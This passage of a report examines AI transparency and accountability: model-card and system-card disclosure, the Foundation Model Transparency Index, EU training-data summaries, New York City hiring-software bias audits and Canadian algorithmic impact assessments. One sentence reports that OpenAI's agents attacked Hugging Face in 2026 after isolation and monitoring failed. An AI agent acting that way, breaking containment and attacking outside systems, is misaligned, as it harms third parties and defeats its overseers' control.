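The average score of these eight companies fell by about 6 points, from 53 to 47, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. Among the six that wrote their own reports in both years, the average barely changed, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset large losses at Meta and OpenAI. A ninth company, AI21 Labs, also wrote its own report, and its score fell slightly. The headline figure therefore overstates the general decline, although this kind of calculation cannot remove the effect of the new indicators.

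Individual answers are better evidence that some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but gave no figure for its newer model. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers assessed a model with public weights in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

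Some companies now explain why they withhold information, but the explanation isn't always more informative than silence. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Google withheld information on 30 indicators but sometimes gave a reason specific to the question, such as the risk that someone who knew its data sources could poison them.

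### Gaps in system cards and agent documentation

System cards can also become less detailed from one model to the next. Wan and colleagues compared OpenAI's disclosures about how it enforces its usage rules. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated classifiers worked together and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. In the card for the later o3 model, it said little more than that the model could refuse some requests for images.

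*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes most system cards for covering only the model, despite their name. They leave out who can log in, what the operator records, how quickly it repairs known flaws and how it isolates the model. These details matter most for AI agents, which act on other software. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the isolation and monitoring around the models had failed, and a card limited to the model would have covered neither.

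The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for naming the technical protocols that let a model work as an agent, and nine companies earned it. This disclosure identifies what an agent can connect to without identifying who can stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents individually, with separate categories for autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety. A buyer comparing two agents built on the same model needs such records because the model card would be the same for both.

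### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The model was already in use, but because Google called it a "preview", the full report was not yet due under the company's own schedule. The label gave Google some discretion over the scope of its voluntary promises.

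Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 "meager". It lacked key results, such as whether testers had been able to get instructions for biological weapons from the model. Bankston suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. These are very different failings, and readers could not tell from the card which had occurred. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported similar complaints two days after the card came out.

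In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. Google told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. It added that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. Google's reply addressed whether testing had happened, but the lawmakers had complained about when the public could read the results. The transparency index, which assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, did not give Google the point for publishing risk results at release, which Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 each earned.

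Google's later record is mixed. In May 2025 it updated the card to cover a newer version of the model, but used the same document for both versions. It was quicker by February 2026, when it published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the release. But the Deep Think dispute that month showed that it was still not always clear which model an evaluation described.

### Europe's training-data summaries

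The EU's AI Act makes one part of a model card mandatory. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, partly so that authors and other rights holders can enforce their rights. They must fill in a template that the European Commission published in July 2025 as a "common minimal baseline". The requirement took effect that August for new models, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

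Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built a test of these summaries from 242 checks. An evaluator marks each one as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to important questions. The summary then receives one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, meaning how well a reader could understand and act on it.

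Early in 2026 the researchers could find only five documents to assess. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public project that had filled in every field for its Apertus models and marked the fields that did not apply. The document scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

A file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 scored worst, at 33% and 25%. In response to a question about whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which is boilerplate that does not answer the question. However, Microsoft had not labelled the file as the required summary, and Phi-4 was old enough that no summary was due until 2027.

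Most leading developers had published nothing by then. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that each was waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of fines prompted some companies to publish. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Its examples show how a company can answer a question too generally for the answer to be useful.

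| Subject | What the lab found | What a rights holder still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Most companies name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version | Look up whether that version includes their pages |
| Websites crawled | No company named specific sites | Learn whether theirs was one of them |
| Name of the crawler | Missing from some summaries, including Mistral's | Block it |
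| Illegal content | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter it | Tell whether Microsoft filtered anything |

By December 2026 the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. All six graded OpenAI summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra summary that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it described the data for releases that did not yet exist.

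The lab also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. Some of these gaps may be breaches. In others, the company may regard the model as a minor variant of one it has already documented, or may have put the summary somewhere obscure. The lab found OpenAI's on a general help page, and came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Because outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, the missing summaries are another case of null compliance.

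A low grade from the lab does not mean that a company broke the law, because the lab's method treats optional fields as mandatory and its researchers chose the weights. Companies also have reasons other than laziness to be vague. A list of crawled websites could help rivals, and it could help copyright holders sue. The second reason is awkward for the companies because the law is partly meant to help rights holders.

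The regulator may not do much to check accuracy either. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether it trained on particular works. Authors have to prove that in national courts, often without details that would help them.

### Can companies game a completeness score?

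Any score that counts filled sections gives companies a reason to write more, and writing more now takes very little effort. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is one of several recent projects that use language models to produce model cards. Such tools could collect useful facts scattered across papers and code, but they could also fill every empty section with plausible text. Readers would then learn very little from a count like the one from 2022.

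Even a careful assessment gives some credit for presentation. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Phi-4 file 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole, which covers matters such as format and structure, and zero for its account of crawled data. Because they graded each section separately, readers can see that the high score was for presentation.

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Nathan Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) raises a broader objection, that the index measures how well a company has documented a commercial product, which the paper considers different from openness. The paper criticised the first edition, and the index's researchers have since tightened many indicators, but parts of the 2025 results support the objection. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they supplied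 facts that nobody outside could have found. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

IBM is the hardest case to interpret. Almost all its answers followed the format of the sample answers the researchers had sent out, so it clearly tailored them to the index. It also gave real figures, including an estimated $10 million cost for building its model, which few competitors disclosed. But the AI Accountability Lab could not find the European summaries for several of IBM's newer Granite models, even though IBM had earned every point for training data in the index. Either the lab missed them or IBM was more open with Stanford's researchers than with the European public.

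These scores reward more than length. Answers in the index got longer in 2025, but Wan and colleagues found that they also addressed the questions more directly. The researchers also noted that many developers publish a model card or technical report that omits basic facts such as the model's size and architecture, and such a document earns no points for those facts, however long it is.

Counting filled sections would also give a developer no credit for correcting itself. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. The section was already full, so the warning would not have changed the count, but it changed how much confidence a reader should have in the results.

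The larger weakness is that the index gives points for disclosing a claim without checking whether it is true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users obtained.

A few of the index's indicators come closer to verification and are hard to satisfy with prose, because they require a company to publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 and IBM made those tests repeatable, and only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material had also appeared in its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

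## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Developers usually write their own model cards without any outside check, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for hiring software. An employer that screens job applicants with certain kinds of software must hire an independent auditor to measure how the software treats different groups, and must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published audit results, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others should have.

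The law, which the City Council passed in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools". These tools help an employer decide whom to hire or promote, for example by scoring how well an applicant matches a job. An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year, and must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website.

The employer must also notify applicants. According to *NYC Local Law 144* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, the notice covers the qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates, the type and source of its data, and how long the employer keeps them. It also explains how to ask for an alternative process. The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree, though lawyers sometimes call this a right to opt out.

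The fine for each violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, but the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for bias audits. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software rejects nearly every Black applicant and still comply. The employer might be breaking anti-discrimination law, but other agencies enforce that. Local Law 144 relies on applicants staying away from employers with bad results, and on employers and software vendors improving their tools to avoid embarrassment.

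### How auditors measure bias

An auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides it by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. The law does not require an audit to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

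Under the four-fifths rule, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Passing or failing the rule does not establish whether a practice is discriminatory.

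Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, women advance at a third of the men's rate, but the audit summary would not show this.

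### How the city narrowed the law

The statute covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. That could describe almost any scoring tool, so the department had to decide how much assistance was substantial. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and changed it again after a second hearing in January 2023. The department issued the final rule that April.

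According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's decision.

| How the employer uses the score | Does the law cover it? |
|---|---|
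| Rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes, the score alone decides |
| Score counts for 50%, experience 30%, education 20% | Yes, the score has the most weight |
| Score counts for 40%, interview 40%, education 20% | No, the interview has equal weight |
| A recruiter sees the score and the CV, then decides | No, if the recruiter gives the CV at least as much weight and the score never overrules the decision |

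An employer might follow the software's ranking almost every time, and its recruiters may not know how much the score influences them, but the employer decides whether the city's bias audit law applies. Wright and colleagues found no vendor that appeared to sell a tool that completely replaces human judgement in hiring, so most employers can point to a person who takes part in the decision.

Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that traced the definition partly to industry lobbying. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, so the employer has to arrange the audit, even though the vendor usually holds the data and code that an auditor needs.

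### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Some employers had put these documents in parts of their websites where an applicant would be unlikely to look.

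Surveys suggest that employers widely use AI in hiring, so these numbers may reflect widespread noncompliance, but they don't prove it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an investigator might find nothing. Some are breaches and others are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it has decided to keep private. It may also have emailed its notice, or posted its documents somewhere hard to find.

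Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. Researchers can count the employers that have shown they comply, but not those that have broken the law.

An employer with a bad audit has good reason to take advantage of this uncertainty. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for staying silent at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. Publishing a low impact ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Silence also does little harm to the employer's reputation, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent employer has a bad audit or is exempt.

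Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found, 96% were above 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Employers may have published good results and withheld bad ones. But vendors also have a strong incentive to adjust their tools to meet the rule, and many tools may treat groups similarly. It is impossible to tell from the published audits how much each explanation contributes.

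### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with 96% of all ratios being above that level, because an audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some low ratios may therefore be statistical noise, especially in small groups. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white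 group.

Many of the audits give little reason to trust a high ratio either. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law permits when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. Some auditors invented their test data by giving imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. These scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the audits don't measure how the tool scores real people.

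Historical data can also mislead, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. A smaller employer, using the same tool with a different cut-off, advances 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.4. Together they advance 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.94. The smaller employer can post that figure, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer.

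Pooling different jobs can hide a problem in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study of hiring tools that could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. In 62% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for.

Pooling may also explain what the researchers call silent duplicates, identical results repeated without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some of the same underlying analyses. Every duplicate the researchers found was in a report by DCI Consulting. This may be legal, but a reader who sees reassuring results from four employers may be seeing the same analysis each time.

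Under the law, each group's impact ratio compares it with the most successful group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did. Those auditors had used some other group as the benchmark, which can make a tool look fairer. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the lowest group's ratio is 0.7 against the top group but 0.84 against the middle one.

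Published audits could also disappear. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The city keeps no public archive, so Gerchick and colleagues made their own permanent copies. One report vanished before they had properly saved it. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the annual audit, stopped using the tool or moved the document.

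Some companies made much stronger claims than this evidence could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version apparently left out how many applicants were in each group and whether any demographic data were missing. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

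### What missing applicants could change

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The auditor must report how many such applicants there are but leaves them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported missing race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, the applicants left out far outnumbered those included.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and also screens 60 people whose sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far these people could move the ratio by assuming that they all belong to the group in question, here women. If the tool selected *s* of *n* known women, and *x* applicants are unknown, the women's true selection rate ranges from *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the men's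 rate, which they hold at 50%, gives the lowest and highest impact ratios.

| Assumption about the 60 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84 |
| All women, all rejected | 42 of 160 (26.25%) | 0.525 |
| All women, all selected | 102 of 160 (63.75%) | 1.275 |
| Half women, all of those women rejected | 42 of 130 (32.3%) | 0.65 |
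| Half women, all of those women selected | 72 of 130 (55.4%) | 1.11 |

The published ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be far below that threshold or could favour women. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8.

The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. The last two rows of the table apply it to the example. Under that assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. Neither percentage estimates how many tools discriminate, and both include any ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

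The calculation does not always give the worst case, because the men's rate could change too. If 45 of the unknown applicants were women the tool rejected and 15 were men it selected, the ratio would be about 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues describe their limits as demonstrative.

An auditor could narrow the range by using the number of applicants of unknown sex that the tool selected, which its records should include. If it selected 27 of the 60, the women's ratio could lie only between about 0.63 and 1.09, with the men's rate still fixed. The law does not require auditors to report this number. For groups with very few applicants, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data can make the ratio meaningless, and the law lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

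### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which could gain business from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

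The 17 findings are potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one. Still, these companies should have been the easiest to check, because the department took their names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department could therefore find faults in published audits but would miss any employer that had failed to publish a required one.

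According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the weak reviews on the department's failure to follow its own procedures. Staff had not used their formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

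The lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants also rarely know whether software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave its score.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations.

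But the department would not study why it received so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's audit. Better reviews will improve the audits that employers publish, but the main weakness remains, because the city will still learn about employers that publish nothing mainly through complaints. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it could.

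### Enforcement in 2026 and the effect on employers

The department became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. An April survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes a settlement of more than $5 million over delivery workers' pay and a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. It lists no case under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues also knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

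Levine has since given AI more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he set out a strategy in autumn 2026 that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, which weakens its earlier argument that it lacked the resources to look for violations. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

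An employer that publishes a low impact ratio may now have less reason to fear federal investigators, but it still has reason to fear a private lawsuit. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal principle that an employment practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. Burrows notes that the principle remains part of the Civil Rights Act.

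Local Law 144 changed some employers' behavior even before the city enforced it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had become reluctant to use automated hiring tools. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. A recruiter may be more biased than the tool, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions. Employers that gave up their tools also have no audit to post, so an investigator would group them with employers that were breaking the law by not posting one.

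New York City's law requires an employer to measure a disparity but not to correct it. Illinois takes a more direct approach through amendments to its human rights law, in force since January 2026, which prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep every version in a public archive. This would stop employers from erasing old results and save applicants from searching websites. It would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool outside the law would still not register an audit. The city could close that gap by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the output.

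## Algorithmic impact assessments in government

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation works out whom an automated system could harm and chooses safeguards before it starts using the system. The method came from environmental and privacy assessments. It differs from New York City's bias audits, which measure how hiring software treats people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) treats audits and impact assessments as separate methods, and the institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* describes assessment as continuing throughout a system's use.

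Anyone with the data can recalculate an auditor's selection rates, but a department's prediction that its system will do little harm is much harder to refute. The value of that prediction therefore depends on the reasons the department gives.

### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's federal government introduced algorithmic impact assessments in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires one for any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, such as granting a visa, or a related assessment about a client. The official in charge must complete the impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use. The directive sets no fixed penalty for failing to do so, and the Treasury Board decides the consequences.

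The department fills in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system receives determines which of four impact levels it is assigned. The directive's 2023 text sets requirements for each level.

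| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside expert review | Who can make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

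A department's answers about safeguards can lower a system's level. If they earn at least 80% of the 77 safeguard points, the department deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 88 risk points, or 52% of the maximum, belongs at Level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, the risk score falls to 74.8, or 44%, which puts the system at Level II, where it can make final decisions without a person. A department earns some safeguard points just by stating that it has a process, such as a documented way to test data for bias, whatever the tests found.

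Departments that don't know an answer on the questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but for questions about risks it makes the system look safer. Departments know least at the design stage, when they first complete the questionnaire, although they must complete it again before launch.

### The assessment of an unemployment-benefit model

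Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts Employment Insurance claims. New information about a claim can require an officer to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise in a normal year, and more than 1.7 million did during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change and send the rest to officers.

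The department answered six questions with the same paragraph, stating that the model will reduce the backlog, ease officers' workload and let them concentrate on critical tasks.

| What the department had to explain | Its answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Why it preferred automation | The stock paragraph | Little, since almost any automated queue has this aim |
| Why the effects would be brief and reversible | The stock paragraph | Nothing about how long a wrong payment might last |
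| Why the effect on rights would be small | The stock paragraph | Nothing about rights |
| Why the effect on ecosystems would be small | Officers can focus on cases that affect clients | Nothing; the answer on health is identical |
| Why the effect on claimants' finances would be small | The model identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%; at worst, it marks someone owed more money as "no change" | A figure to question and a particular harm to look for |

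The financial answer is by far the best, but the 90% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged. In that case, about 1,000 of every 10,000 claims the department closes should have led to a higher or lower benefit. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that are truly unchanged, which would not show how many underpaid people it misses.

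Some of the yes-or-no answers are hard to reconcile. The department said the system connects to other IT systems, but also claimed a safeguard point for using the information in a closed system with no such connections. It said the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees and is usually harder to explain than a single tree. The department also answered "no", without having to explain why, when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, though they were people claiming unemployment benefits.

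The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier scoring table, which appears to match this assessment, had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is about 24%, and three more would have reached the 26% needed for Level II. The department would then have had to get an outside expert review and publish a notice that it was using the system.

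The notice matters because the department planned to rely partly on clients to catch errors. Officers would check some closed cases at random, and would recalculate any claim if the client asked about it. A client who does not know that a model closed the case has less reason to ask.

### Tools outside the duty

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has published many algorithmic impact assessments, but its *Uses of technology across the department* marks five of the 20 tools it covers as not requiring one. One of the five handles electronic travel authorisations and can give final approval to some applications without an officer. It is exempt because the department built it before assessments became mandatory.

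The other four assign applications, including those for study permits, to officers. The department holds that a tool needs no impact assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. But the directive also covers a "related assessment" about a client, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. The department has discretion to make the first decision on whether sorting applicants falls within this wording.

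The list marks one more assessment as "in progress", for a tool that gathers an application's details into a single spreadsheet. That description matches Chinook, which the department has used since 2018, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Immigration lawyers complained that officers using Chinook relied on condensed information and issued generic refusals. The department replied that Chinook was an Excel-based tool that made no decisions.

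The directive does not apply to some bodies, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also excluded national security systems.

### Visa triage and a late assessment

The immigration department's best-known assessment covers a system for processing visitor visa applications. The system sorts overseas applications by complexity and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each person is admissible to Canada, and only an officer can refuse an application.

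Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* dates the pilot, on applications from China, to 2018. The department published the algorithmic assessment on 21 January 2022. Three days later, its *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022) announced that the system was being extended to all overseas applications. The assessment came before the expansion but years after the department had begun using the technology on real applicants, so it could hardly have shaped the original design. The delay did not necessarily breach the directive, because the pilot predated it.

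Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a 2018 outside review by the National Research Council, a federal research body, and a warning that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The review was still more informative than the questionnaire. Its reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, explained how the department had trained and tested it, and suggested trying more complex methods such as random forests. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

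Das and colleagues found much less detail in the assessment itself. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long answer. The department gave little information about which features of an application the model uses, how it defines complexity, or how the sorting affects the outcome. It reported having documents on bias testing and data quality but repeatedly said they were not public. It rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications and makes positive findings.

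The researchers compared this rating with Reddit posts by visa applicants, who described long waits, unexplained refusals and missed family visits. The posts show that visa decisions matter a great deal to applicants, but they can't show that the triage system caused any particular delay or refusal. Only about 5% of the collected posts were specifically about visitor visas. An assessment could have addressed the question directly by reporting how long applicants in each tier waited and how often officers refused them.

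The Canadian government has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identifies the timing of publication as an issue. Before 2023, departments had to complete an assessment before launch, but the directive set no deadline for publishing it. The later version requires departments to complete and publish the assessment before launch. GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, also describes a new guide meant to improve the "consistency and quality" of departments' answers.

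### How many systems should have an assessment?

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) presented it as a way for Canadians to learn where and how the government uses AI. The register's 409 entries come from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026).

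The immigration department had published seven assessments by late 2023 and said that no other department had published more. Comparing the total of published assessments with all 409 registered systems would be misleading, because only 39% of the systems, or about 160, were in production, and many of these do office work such as translating or summarising documents. About 86% of all the registered systems are for internal use, though an internal tool can still affect the public. The border agency, for example, uses one that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods.

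The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that, under the government's own rule, departments are supposed to publish their assessments on its open-data portal, and that "some are" there. She suggests linking each system in the register to its assessment. Without those links, a missing assessment is another case of null compliance.

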